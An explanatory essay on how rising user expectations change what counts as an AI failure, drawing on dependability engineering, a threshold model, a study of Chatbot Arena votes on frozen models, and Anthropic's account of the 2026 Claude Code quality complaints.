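# How rising user expectations change what counts as an AI failure

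## What a failure is measured against

An AI failure occurs when an AI system does worse than some standard. Engineers have argued over how to define failure since long before modern AI, and their definitions mostly assume a written specification of what the system must do. Nobody has written down the right output for every request a person might make of a chatbot, so users, courts and regulators often judge it by what they expect of it. Those expectations can rise as the systems improve. People may then start to call behaviour they once accepted a failure. They may also use the system differently, for instance by checking its work less, and so change how much harm the behaviour does.

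Suppose a doctor's office uses AI software to transcribe voicemail, under a contract that allows up to 5% of the words in a message to be wrong. A patient leaves a 40-word message that includes "I can't take penicillin", and the software writes "can" for "can't". One wrong word in 40 is 2.5%, so the transcript meets the contract, but the nurse who reads it would still call it a bad transcript. *AI Mismatches* (Saxena, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes moderate accuracy in speech recognition as enough for voicemail, because people can generally follow the text despite some errors, but inadequate for court transcripts, where the precise wording is crucial. The precise wording is also crucial in the penicillin message, even though it is a voicemail.

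### Four standards

The contract in this example is a specification, a written and testable statement of what a system must do. It is useful because the vendor and the doctor can both apply it and get the same answer. The nurse instead judges the software by an expectation, a belief about what it will or should do. Nobody negotiated that expectation, and the nurse may not have been aware of it until the software failed to meet it.

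Measuring by harm gives a different result again. The wrong word hurts nobody if the nurse plays the recording before passing the message on, but it may badly hurt the patient if the doctor reads only the transcript and prescribes penicillin. Compilers of AI incident databases disagree about whether a near miss counts. The remaining standard is the performance of a comparator, which can be a person, a system or a product. The new transcript would be an improvement on one from last year's software that got four words wrong, but worse than a receptionist's note that misspelled the drug and kept the "can't".

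People often turn one of these standards into another. Del Frate (2012), in *Failure of Engineering Artifacts*, recounts how Ford introduced an ignition module in the early 1980s to beat the reliability of Japanese cars. Ford turned that comparison into a requirement that no more than 1.6 of every 100 installed modules come back under warranty. Returns ran so far above that figure that Ford issued a recall. Many individual modules worked well, particularly in colder regions, but the module still failed as a type. People often judge AI systems in the same way, since a system that answers millions of questions will get some wrong, and they disagree about how many errors are acceptable.

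### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system, has the most careful vocabulary for failure. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) distinguish failures, errors and faults, terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is a part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the known or supposed cause of an error. Faults can lie dormant until an input activates them, and many errors never reach the user.

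In the doctor's office, the fault might be that the developers trained the software on too little telephone speech. This fault has no effect while callers have a clear line. When a bad line cuts off the end of "can't", the software ranks "can" as the more likely word, and that ranking is an error. A later step might correct the word by checking the draft against the patient's allergy record. Without such a step, the wrong word reaches the nurse.

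The contract permits that event, so whether it is a failure depends on how one treats a specification that is wrong. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by the system's function, meaning what the system is for, and treat the specification as a possibly inadequate description of that function. A service can therefore comply with its specification and still fail. The cause is then a "specification fault", such as an omission or an unwarranted assumption. The vendor's contract has such an omission because it counts every word as equally important. Avižienis and colleagues acknowledge that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

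Avižienis and colleagues also describe a higher-level failure, the dependability failure, which occurs when a system's service failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The people who decide what is acceptable can change their minds. Their example is the Advanced Automation System, a planned replacement for ageing US air traffic control computers. The initial requirement allowed complete outages of 3 seconds a year, but a new contract in 1994 relaxed this a hundredfold, to 5 minutes. A system that went down for one minute a year would have failed the old requirement but easily met the new one. Avižienis and colleagues present the original figure as a fault in its own right, an unjustifiably high requirement of the sort that drives up costs and can make a project fail.

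By contrast, the system safety specialist Nancy Leveson defines failure in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as the non-performance of an intended function, with the intended function determined by the stated requirements. A component that meets its requirements has not failed, even if they call for something undesirable. Her main example is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs during descent, the legs produced spurious signals, as engineers knew such legs normally would. The software followed its requirements by interpreting the signals as a landing, and it shut down the descent engines, causing the spacecraft to crash. Neither the legs nor the software failed by Leveson's definition, though the software presumably did by the definition of Avižienis and colleagues, because of a specification fault.

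Leveson draws the line there because engineers who believe that accidents come from failures will try to make each part more reliable, and more reliable parts would not have saved the lander. Leveson (2003), in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering*, says more generally that serious accidents have occurred while every component was working exactly as specified. SEBoK's *Failure (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, includes a similar definition, under which a part fails when it does not perform as its specification requires.

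Both camps could agree on every fact about the lander and disagree only about which word to use. That choice matters more for AI. Leveson observes that there can be no failure where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, because any behaviour is acceptable. A general-purpose chatbot has few specified requirements, so whether it has failed depends mostly on assumed ones, which are hard to tell from expectations.

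*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes Leveson's 1995 book as defining failure by a system's "expected function". The word "expected" is probably a slip, since Peter Ladkin quotes "intended function" from page 172 of the same book, and *Engineering a Safer World* also uses that phrase. The difference matters because what a system's designers intended does not change when its users come to expect more.

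### Expectation as a test of failure

Scott and Yampolskiy also stretch the term "AI failure" to include Chinese software that blocks mention of the Tiananmen Square massacre on social media. They grant that the software does exactly what its operators intend, but count it as a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful.

Cases like this show what Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, which examines whether AI products work at all and looks for a definition of working. "Fitness for a product's intended use" is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible; no software can read criminality from a face. Meeting the vendor's claims is also incomplete, because the vendor may choose a specification that does not solve the customer's problem, as the transcription vendor did. The paper rejects "meeting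 stakeholder expectations" as too broad because it mixes wider ethical concerns with performance. Someone who objects to censorship objects more, if anything, when the censoring software works. Calling that software a failure hides the difference between a product that needs repair and one that its critics think nobody should build.

Raji and colleagues sort 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 into a taxonomy rather than settling on a single definition of failure. Its branches are impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment and failures of communication. The communication branch covers vendors who falsify, overstate or misrepresent what a system can do. This branch makes expectations part of what counts as failure, since the seller's claims created them.

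A narrower objection is that customers may expect too little. Del Frate describes an exchange in which Chillarege proposed defining software failure as an unmet customer expectation, an inability to do useful work with the product, or both. Yellman replied that engineers will call a product a failure if it demonstrably performs below its specification, whatever the customers think. If the patients and staff of the doctor's office had only seen very bad transcripts, they might accept one with 10% of its words wrong, but the vendor would still have breached the contract.

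User expectations can still be one test of failure among several, though these objections show that they shouldn't be the only one. When people use a system in ways nobody specified, expectations may be the only test available.

### Requirements, assumptions and specifications

The contract the lawyers wrote with the transcription vendor did not match what the doctor wanted. Requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that works out what a system is for, provides a framework for finding where the mismatch arose. Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set it out in their 1997 paper *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*. The paper's central claim, in Zave's summary, is that the environment is "the only thing" that matters for requirements.

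The framework divides what people say about a system into three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* page lists for its students. A requirement expresses what the customer wants to be true in the world. A domain assumption describes what is true in the world whatever the machine does. A specification describes behaviour that programmers can implement directly, and that helps to bring the requirement about. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes the relation between them as

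E, S ⊢ R

where E stands for the assumptions about the environment, S for the specification and R for the requirement. The symbol ⊢ means that R follows from E and S by reasoning alone, with no further knowledge of the world.

Jackson's example is a lift. The customer requires the car to stop at the floor, but the machine can only read a sensor and switch a motor. Two facts about the equipment connect these actions to the requirement. The sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor stops. A machine that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on will therefore leave the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. If the brakes wear and the car coasts 12 inches, it stops 3.75 inches above the floor and passengers trip. The software still meets its specification (S), but the requirement (R) is no longer met because the assumptions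 about the equipment (E) are now false.

In the doctor's office, R is that the doctor learns which drugs the patient cannot take. S is that at most 5% of the words in a transcript are wrong. E, which is unwritten, is that the nurse plays the recording of any message about medicine. A rough transcript is therefore good enough, because it only has to show what the message is about. Then the vendor improves the software, and after some months of transcripts that are nearly always right, the nurse stops playing the recordings. The software now makes fewer errors than S allows, but the next time it writes "can" for "can't", the error reaches the doctor because nobody has checked the recording.

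Jackson allows for this possibility. E has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running, and Jackson lists human habits and skills among the things whose changes are notoriously hard to predict. The nurse's habit is a form of reliance, which means acting on a system's output, with or without checking it. The harm can grow even if nobody's standard for a good transcript has changed.

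Requirements can change too. In *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality* (1984), Noriaki Kano and colleagues proposed asking customers how they would feel if a product had a given feature, and how they would feel if it did not. A feature is "attractive" if its presence delights people and its absence leaves them unmoved. It is "must-be" if people take its presence for granted and resent its absence. Other features fall in between and please people in proportion to how well they work. Kano observed that features tend to drift from attractive towards must-be, and later reported that the television remote control had gone from one to the other between the early 1980s and the late 1990s. A television sold without one would have disappointed nobody at the start of that period, but most buyers would have thought it defective by the end. This shows that a product can begin to fail its customers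 without changing. The parallel with AI is loose, since a television either has a remote control or lacks one, while accuracy comes in degrees.

### What people predict and what they think they are owed

The word "expect" covers two beliefs. A predictive expectation is a belief about what a system will do, while a normative expectation is a belief about what it should do. Normative expectations also include what the law says people may count on, as when a court in a product liability case asks what safety people are entitled to expect. A user who knows that chatbots sometimes invent references may predict an invented one and still believe the chatbot should not produce it. Better systems give people reason to predict better results, but whether people also come to feel entitled to those results may depend on the use.

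The distinction roughly matches the two effects of rising expectations. The nurse predicted that the transcripts would be right, and so stopped playing the recordings. Calling the penicillin transcript a failure is a normative judgement, and the nurse could still make it even after predicting the mistake.

Most research on expectation and satisfaction concerns the predictive kind of expectation. In *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980), Richard Oliver argued that people form an expectation before they use a product, then feel satisfied or dissatisfied according to whether it did better or worse than they expected. He tested the model on people who had and had not taken a flu vaccine. Anol Bhattacherjee applied this approach, known as expectation-confirmation theory, to software in *Understanding Information Systems Continuance* (2001). He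 surveyed online banking users and found that those whose expectations had been confirmed were more satisfied and found the service more useful, and that both of these made them more inclined to keep using it. In Oliver's model, raising expectations does not always lower satisfaction. A high expectation makes disappointment more likely, but it also pulls satisfaction up because it serves as a baseline for the final judgement, and the net result depends on which influence is stronger. Satisfaction also differs from acceptance, since the nurse may be disappointed by a transcript and still find it good enough to use.

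### A threshold model

Del Frate reproduces a diagram that engineers use to explain the traditional definition of failure. It plots an item's performance, such as a pump's output pressure, against time. The curve falls as the pump wears out, and the pump fails when the curve crosses a horizontal line marking the acceptable limit. How close the curve came to the line before then does not matter. Rising expectations move the line up, so it can cross the curve even if the pump's performance has not changed.

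Call the quality of a result q, and call the quality that it must reach before a person accepts it r, the acceptance threshold. The result fails when q is less than r. If a system's results vary in quality according to a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of results that fail is

Φ((r − μ)/σ)

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The numbers that follow are invented. An old system has a mean quality of 70 and a standard deviation of 10, and its users accept anything of 60 or above. The threshold is one standard deviation below the mean, so 16% of results fail. A new system has a mean of 80 with the same spread, and meanwhile the users have raised their threshold to 70. The threshold is again one standard deviation below the mean, and 16% fail.

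| | Threshold 60 | Threshold 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Old system (mean 70) | 16% fail | 50% fail |
| New system (mean 80) | 2% fail | 16% fail |

The system improved by one standard deviation, but complaints did not change because users' expectations also rose. Users now reject half of what the old system produces. The higher threshold adds 14 percentage points to the new system's failure rate and 34 to the old system's, so no single number measures how many failures are due to rising expectations.

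The average threshold can also rise without any user becoming stricter. Suppose the old system serves both a billing clerk, who is content with a quality of 50, and a nurse, who needs 70. It fails the clerk 2% of the time and the nurse half the time. If the early users are mostly clerks and the later ones include many nurses, the overall failure rate rises. This applies Saxena and colleagues' point about voicemail and court transcripts to a changing population of users. Greater consistency would lower the failure rate. If the new system's standard deviation were 5 instead of 10, only 2% of its results would fall below the higher threshold of 70.

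The model puts quality on a single scale, but the penicillin transcript scores very well on word accuracy and very badly on usefulness to a doctor. When people switch from one scale to the other, their standard changes in a way that r cannot represent. The model also omits harm, which depends on what people do with a result after they accept it. It is useful because it shows that a failure rate alone cannot separate a change in the system from a change in the people who judge it. Separating them requires holding one fixed, for instance by having people keep judging an AI model that never changes, as voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena have done.

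## Chatbot Arena votes on models that never changed

People often complain that their AI assistant has got worse. Some of them are right, because companies update models without renaming them, and an update can make a model perform worse. But people might also complain if the assistant had stayed the same and their standards had risen. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) looked for rising standards in 1,260,967 votes cast on the website Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. All of these votes were on models that did not change, yet visitors rejected the same models' answers more and more often. The rise itself is hard to doubt, but it is less certain that higher standards caused it, mainly because the records do not include what the visitors asked.

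### How Arena collects votes

Chatbot Arena lets anyone compare chatbots for free. The research organisation LMSYS launched it in April 2023, and Arena, the company that now runs it, reports more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two models, which the site picks and labels "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one of the answers, calling a tie, or pressing a button marked "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors cannot mark a model down for its reputation.

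Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who created the platform, explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get many different people to follow one grading scale. They rank the chatbots on a leaderboard using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that infers each chatbot's strength from its wins and losses against the others.

The "both are bad" button asks a different question. In the threshold model's terms, with q now meaning quality as the voter perceives it, a voter with threshold r rejects both answers when

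max(q_A, q_B) < r

which means that even the better answer is not good enough. A vote for A says only that q_A is greater than q_B, whatever r may be. Arena therefore collects relative judgements, about which answer is better, and absolute judgements, about whether either is acceptable. The buttons do not separate the two cleanly. A voter who finds both answers poor, but A slightly less so, could reasonably press "A is better" or "both are bad". Chen and colleagues suggest that platforms ask both questions about every pair of answers.

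### Which models count as frozen

In this study, a frozen model is one whose version is fixed. Of the 129 models on Arena in the period, 33 were dated snapshots, such as gpt-4-0314, which their vendors published as unchanging versions. Another 73 were open-weight models, such as llama-2-70b-chat, whose trained parameters anyone could download. The remaining 23 had names, such as gemini-pro, that could point to a changing model, so Chen and colleagues excluded them. Comparisons between frozen models covered 2,231 different pairings and accounted for 70% of the votes in the period.

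Suppose voters reject both answers in 12% of the contests between gpt-4-0613 and claude-2.0 one autumn, and in 18% the next spring (these numbers are invented). Since neither model has changed, either the voters have changed, they are asking different questions, or the platform is running or displaying the models differently. Tracking the same pair over time also removes the effect of model turnover. Arena kept adding strong models and retiring weak ones, which would change the overall rejection rate even if every voter's standard stayed the same.

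Few pairs lasted long enough to show a trend by themselves. Half of the votes belong to pairs that visitors judged for 2.1 months or less, and visitors cast 92% of the votes in 2024. The study therefore combines many overlapping pairs in a regression, which in its simplest form is

share of "both are bad" votes = α_p + β × (months since May 2023)

Each pair p has its own starting level, α_p, and β is the monthly change shared by all pairs. Only changes within a pair can affect β, so it does not matter that the pairs on the site in 2024 were better than those in 2023.

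### Harsher verdicts on the same pairs

The estimate of β is 1.71 percentage points a month, with a standard error of 0.18, and the average share is 17.1%. Using only the 2024 votes gives 1.91. Chen and colleagues also estimated each month separately instead of fitting a straight line. The share for a given pair was 6.5 points above its May 2023 level by December 2023 and 17.8 points above it by August 2024. That is about 1.2 points a month over the fifteen months, noticeably less than the slope of the line. They multiply the slope by twelve to get an annual rate of about 21 points, which is therefore probably too high for the period as a whole.

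A simpler comparison, without regression, uses the fourteen model pairs that received at least fifty votes in each of two periods, May to October 2023 and February to August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose for all fourteen pairs, and overall it went from 15.5% to 23.3%. The later votes came an average of 5.3 months after the earlier ones, so the increase was about 1.5 percentage points a month. The pairs included some of the strongest available in 2023 as well as pairs of small open-weight models.

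Across the whole platform, however, the share of votes rejecting both answers barely changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024. The models had improved greatly in that time. A model drawn from the August 2024 contests would be expected to score about 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 contests. This resembles the invented example in the previous section, in which a better system and a higher threshold left the failure rate at 16%. If verdicts on a fixed pair of models had not become 17.8 points harsher, simple subtraction suggests that voters in August 2024 would have rejected both answers only about 3% of the time. This estimate is crude, because the figure for fixed pairs is uncertain by several points, but it shows roughly how much improvement is missing from the overall share.

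### Absolute and relative judgements

The additional "both are bad" votes replaced votes for one answer or the other, which fell by 1.62 points a month, while ties stayed level. When voters did choose an answer, they still chose the stronger model's about two-thirds of the time. In 2024 the trend in that proportion was 0.00 points a month, and the margin of error allows for a total change of at most 1.9 points in either direction. Over the same months the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023, when it once fell 9.4 points below its initial level, though few people were voting then and on few models.

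Chen and colleagues had predicted this difference from psychological research going back to L. L. Thurstone's 1927 work on comparative judgement. People choosing between two answers on a screen can look at both, but when they decide whether an answer is good enough, they have to compare it with a standard in their head, which can change without their noticing.

Researchers who test speech technology have dealt with this problem for years. They often ask listeners to grade recordings on a five-point scale from bad to excellent, a method called absolute category rating. *MUSHRA-1S* (Lechler and Balić, 2025) warns that such ratings are "not truly absolute". One reason is range-equalising bias: listeners tend to spread their grades over the whole scale, so a recording's grade depends on what else is in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized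 Speech* (Cooper and Yamagishi, 2023) retested the top 11 of 187 systems from an earlier listening test. Only systems that had not clearly differed in the original test swapped places. Another reason is that listeners expect more once they have heard better systems. For this, *MUSHRA-1S* cites *Back to the Future* (Le Maguer, King and Harte, 2022), which tested leading speech synthesis systems from a 2013 competition alongside modern ones.

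Voters' stable preference for the stronger model makes carelessness a less likely explanation for their harsher verdicts. Careless voters would have picked the weaker model more often, moving the stronger model's share towards half. Carelessness is a problem on open platforms, and *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, by Zhao, Rush and Goyal, showed that a model's rank can change by up to five places if only 10% of votes are of poor quality. The test does not rule out voters who pressed "both are bad" without reading, however, because they would not affect the stronger model's share. *ChatGPT kiedyś odpowiadał lepiej?* (2026), in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, misreported the stable preference as evidence that users had stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones.

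### Other explanations for the rise

Chen and colleagues found the rise in almost every subset of votes they examined. It is smaller in some subsets, mostly because voters rejected those answers less often to begin with. In all the subsets below, the share rose each month by roughly a tenth of its average.

| Votes included | Rise per month (points) | Average share of "both are bad" | Rise divided by average |
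|---|---|---|---|
| All frozen pairs | 1.71 | 17.1% | 10% |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic snapshots | 1.41 | 13.0% | 11% |
| Open-weight models | 2.12 | 23.2% | 9% |
| Models with stable answer length | 1.16 | 11.9% | 10% |
| Easy, single-turn English prompts | 1.30 | 14.7% | 9% |
| Pairs on the site for at least six months | 1.10 | 12.4% | 9% |

Arena's early visitors may have been enthusiasts and its later ones sceptics, so "both are bad" votes could have become more common without any individual becoming harsher. To test this, the study follows voters by an identifier that LMSYS derived from their network address. Among the 24,508 identifiers with votes at least a month apart, the share of "both are bad" votes from the same identifier rose by 1.90 points a month. When the same identifier judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though with far fewer votes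 and a standard error of 0.68. A change in who votes therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole rise. The test is limited because identifiers don't match people exactly. A university's address may cover different students each term, and one person may vote from home, from work and on a phone.

New voters also became harsher. The share of people whose first recorded vote was "both are bad" rose by 1.25 percentage points with each later month of arrival, and for the same pair of models it was 11.6 points higher in August 2024 than in May 2023. These voters may have had higher standards from using better chatbots elsewhere, or Arena may have started to attract more demanding people. The data can't separate the two explanations.

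LMSYS also edited the voting page's code 56 times in the period, and a new layout might, for example, make the "both are bad" button easier to find. Allowing the share to jump at each of the eleven largest edits raises the estimated trend to 2.61 points a month, while allowing a jump at all 56 lowers it to 1.03. The jumps at the largest edits were about the same size as those at comparison dates without a major edit. Changes to the page are therefore a poor explanation for why the share rose, but the estimated size of the rise depends a good deal on how one allows for them.

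A company can also run an unchanged model differently, such as by giving it new standing instructions or limiting the length of its answers. Such changes often affect how much a model writes, so the study checked answer length for 40 frozen models and found it stable in only eight. The answers of llama-3-70b-instruct grew by 5.9% a month, even after adjusting for its opponents and the length of the prompts. Its weights were fixed, so either someone changed how it ran or visitors began asking for things that need longer answers. Still, verdicts on the eight stable models became harsher at about the same proportional rate as verdicts on the rest, so these changes probably explain little of the rise.

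A more serious possibility is that prompts got harder. People may ask for more as they learn what chatbots can do, and a frozen model will do worse on harder tasks. The log contains no prompt text, but LMSYS had a language model tag every prompt by the same criteria, such as whether it required problem solving or specialist knowledge. Adjusting for these tags, for the prompt's language, and for whether it involved code or mathematics lowers the trend only from 1.71 to 1.63.

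That result is reassuring only if the tags capture difficulty well. Requests for a simple Python function and a hard one could have identical tags. Even with prompt and conversation length added, the measured features explain only 2% of the variation in votes on a given pair. Chen and colleagues calculate that unmeasured features would have to matter 36 times as much as the measured ones to eliminate the trend. But this assumes that a complete description of the prompts would explain only 2.6% of the variation. If such a description would explain 10%, which seems plausible, the unmeasured features would have to matter only 2.7 times as much as the measured ones.

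The other findings do not rule out harder prompts either. Individual voters can ask harder questions over time, and newcomers can start with harder questions than earlier newcomers did. If both models fail at a new kind of task, voters will reject both more often but still prefer the stronger model on tasks the models can do. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a 2025 analysis by the site's operators, reports a substantial increase in hard prompts and coding prompts. Some of that increase may be due to a change of classifier, because the operators had meanwhile switched to one that recognised 60% of hard prompts instead of 49%.

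Harder prompts could be a result of rising expectations. As chatbots improve, a person who used to ask for a limerick may start asking for a business plan. A frozen model that wrote good limericks may write bad business plans, and a voter who rejects the plan may be applying the same standard as before. The study's title would then be misleading, because voters would not have become pickier.

### Adaptation-level theory

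Chen and colleagues explain the harsher verdicts with adaptation-level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson set out in a 1964 book. In this theory, people judge a thing against a reference point, the adaptation level, based on their experience of similar things. Suppose, for simplicity, that the reference point is the average quality of all the answers a person has read. After 100 answers of quality 70, it is 70. One answer of quality 90 raises it only to 70.2, but 100 such answers raise it to 80. An answer of quality 75 would have seemed good when the reference point was 70 but would now seem disappointing.

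Researchers who apply expectation-confirmation theory to software usually study what people expect of a particular product and how using it changes their expectations. Users of a frozen model have little reason to expect more of it. In adaptation-level theory, the reference point can rise because competing products improve, which seems necessary to explain the Arena result. Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell used similar reasoning in 1971 to describe a "hedonic treadmill", on which better circumstances raise people's reference point until they are about as satisfied as before. The nearly constant share of "both are bad" votes across Arena fits that description.

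If the reference point pools a lot of experience, a single impressive answer should hardly affect it. The study tested this by checking whether people voted more harshly just after seeing a strong model. The site picks the models, so voters could not choose whether their previous contest included a strong one. When the previous model was rated 100 points higher, the share of "both are bad" votes was 0.11 percentage points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero. When comparing votes from the same identifier, the share was 0.25 percentage points lower, so if anything people voted slightly less harshly after seeing a stronger model.

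This is good evidence against momentary contrast, the idea that an answer looks worse because the last one was excellent. It is only weak evidence for adaptation-level theory, because harder prompts would not produce a momentary effect either. A direct test would require data on which other AI systems each voter had used, which Arena does not record. The average rating of the models on the site cannot replace that data, because it rose almost in a straight line and would match anything else that grew steadily over the same months. Verdicts also did not consistently become harsher when a new top model appeared. They became about 5 points harsher when gpt-4o arrived in May 2024, but slightly milder when gpt-4-turbo arrived a month earlier. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which people use stronger or weaker AI and then rate the same saved answers, with a follow-up to see how long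 any effect lasts.

Even if the judges changed, their threshold may not have risen. Voters may have learned to read more closely and notice invented facts or broken code that they used to miss. In the model, closer reading lowers the perceived quality q and leaves r unchanged, but it produces the same vote as a higher threshold, and the study counts both as becoming pickier. The difference matters when deciding whether a system has failed, because a higher threshold means voters now reject answers they would once have knowingly accepted, while closer reading means the answers were always flawed and the earlier votes were too generous. Researchers could separate the two by planting known errors in answers and checking whether voters notice them.

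### Removing the drift with frozen references

If verdicts on all the frozen models become harsher together, some of the models can serve as a reference for the others. Chen and colleagues tried this on eighteen models that had enough votes. For a model such as gpt-4-0613, the method has four steps.

1. Set aside every vote on a pair that includes gpt-4-0613.
2. Use the remaining frozen pairs to estimate how much harsher or milder verdicts were in each month.
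3. Subtract each month's estimate from the verdicts on gpt-4-0613's own pairs.
4. Estimate the trend that is left.

Suppose the share of "both are bad" votes rises by 6 percentage points on the other pairs between January and April. A 7-point rise on gpt-4-0613's pairs would leave only 1 point to explain, while a 15-point rise would leave 9, which would suggest a problem specific to that model.

Before the correction, seventeen of the eighteen models had a significant upward trend, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Someone tracking each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. After the correction, the average fell to 0.19, though three models still had a significant upward trend and one had a significant downward trend. The correction for each model excludes votes on that model, so the improvement does not come just from fitting the data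 closely.

The method works whether voters raised their standards, read more closely or asked harder questions, as long as the change affected all the models alike. For the same reason, it can't distinguish between these causes. It would also hide a fault that affected every model, such as a site bug that cut all answers short. Saved answers to saved prompts would be a stricter reference, because frozen models still receive new prompts.

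The speech test that Lechler and Balić propose also uses frozen references. Listeners rate one system at a time, alongside the same clean recording and the same deliberately poor one in every test. When the researchers replaced the poor recording with a better one, the systems under test received lower scores. Replacing a frozen reference can therefore shift a platform's scores, so the platform would be wise to run the old and new references together for a while to measure the difference.

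Chen and colleagues do not think platforms should always remove the drift, because people's needs may really have risen. If users now depend on chatbots for work they once did themselves, an answer that was adequate in 2023 may no longer be, and a corrected score would hide that. They recommend reporting two figures, one against a fixed standard and one against the current standard. A company needs the first to check whether an update damaged its model and the second to judge whether its customers are satisfied.

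### Leaderboards and training labels

Arena's leaderboard depends mainly on relative judgements, so harsher voters distort it less than they would a table of approval rates. LMArena keeps its scores comparable over time by holding one frozen model, mixtral-8x7b-instruct-v0.1, at 1114 points and scoring the others relative to it. This keeps the scale fixed, but the scores don't measure whether people find any of the answers acceptable.

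Absolute judgements can still affect the scores. In *Human level representation?*, a discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, a user quoted rating code that treats "both are bad" as a tie, with half a win for each model, and pointed out that this brings the two models' scores closer together. If the stronger model in a pair wins two-thirds of the decisive votes, and 64% of all votes are decisive, its rating under that rule would be about 75 points higher than its rival's. If voters then reject both answers more often and the decisive share falls to 50%, the gap shrinks to about 58 points, even though nobody has changed their mind about which model is better.

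Relative rankings can also depend on very few votes. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, Tamara Broderick of MIT and colleagues found that removing two votes changed which model topped Arena's leaderboard. Even a preference that is stable over time can be too slight to rank two close models reliably.

Developers also use human judgements in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce more of the kind of answers people approve of. Judgements about which of two answers is better should keep much of their meaning from year to year if the Arena result also applies to paid raters, but labels that mark an answer as acceptable or unacceptable may not. In the invented example with the 16% failure rate, a developer who combined the labels from before and after the threshold rose would conclude that the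 old and new systems were equally good.

Chen and colleagues therefore argue that absolute labels should be dated. Whether a developer should correct old labels depends on the purpose, since recent ones may be a better guide to what users now want. Chen and colleagues did not train any models on the votes, so the practical harm from mixing labels from different years is unknown.

### Votes after August 2024

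The study is only a few weeks old, and nobody seems to have replicated or seriously criticised it yet. Its data end just before OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, a type that works through a problem at length before answering. Arena's Peter Gostev (2026) described later votes in a talk, *What Do Models Still Suck At?*. He found that in contests between the top 25 models, voters rejected both answers 17–20% of the time before reasoning models, about 12% after o1, and about 9% in the most recent period.

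The near-constant share of 2023 and 2024 therefore did not last, at least among leading models. Gostev did not compare frozen pairs, so voters' standards may have kept rising while the models improved faster. Gostev thinks expectations and prompts both changed, and uses this to explain why dissatisfaction sometimes rose in particular categories even though models were not getting worse. In expert software questions, dissatisfaction fell from 23.5% in the second quarter of 2024 to 13% in the first quarter of 2026.

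Researchers could learn more by repeating the frozen-pair analysis on these later votes, ideally with the prompts included. LMArena has released 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 with the full text and the votes. That period is short but long enough to check whether voters became harsher about similar questions, which was not possible with the earlier log.

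## The Claude Code complaints of 2026: a worse product or a higher standard?

Visitors to Chatbot Arena became harsher about models that had stayed the same. In March and April 2026, many users of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, said it had become less capable. On 16 April, Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned a similar theory, that people had got used to a tool that once felt magical and were now noticing its flaws. A week later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes the company had made to the product, which had got worse even though the model's weights had not changed.

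### Three changes around the same model

A coding agent such as Claude Code consists of a language model and a "harness", the software that gives the model its standing instructions, runs the commands the model generates and decides how much of the earlier conversation is passed to it. Anthropic made all three changes in the harness. They did not affect programmers who used the same models directly through the company's programming interface (API).

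| Change | In effect (2026) | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Shorter waits | Users preferred better work |
| Deletion of old reasoning after a break | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper resumption | A bug kept deleting it |
| Limit on the length of answers | 16 to 20 April | Less wordy output | Coding quality fell |

The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. Anthropic introduced Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February at high effort, and some users found that it reasoned for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In the company's tests, medium effort was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks, so Anthropic made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent, and after five weeks the company restored high effort.

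The second change affected the model's record of its own reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation, so that the model can later see why it edited a file. It also stores the processed conversation in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper. After an hour's break the cache has expired and the system must process everything again, so Anthropic decided to delete old reasoning once at that point. Because of a bug, the code instead deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. If a programmer came back from lunch to a half-finished repair, the model could continue working, but with less and less record of why it had chosen that repair. It seemed forgetful and repetitive, and it made odd choices of tool. Anthropic believes the bug also stopped the cache from working, which would explain separate complaints that people were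 reaching their usage limits too quickly.

Anthropic introduced the length limit with a new model, Opus 4.7, which tended to write a lot. The model was instructed to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the limit.

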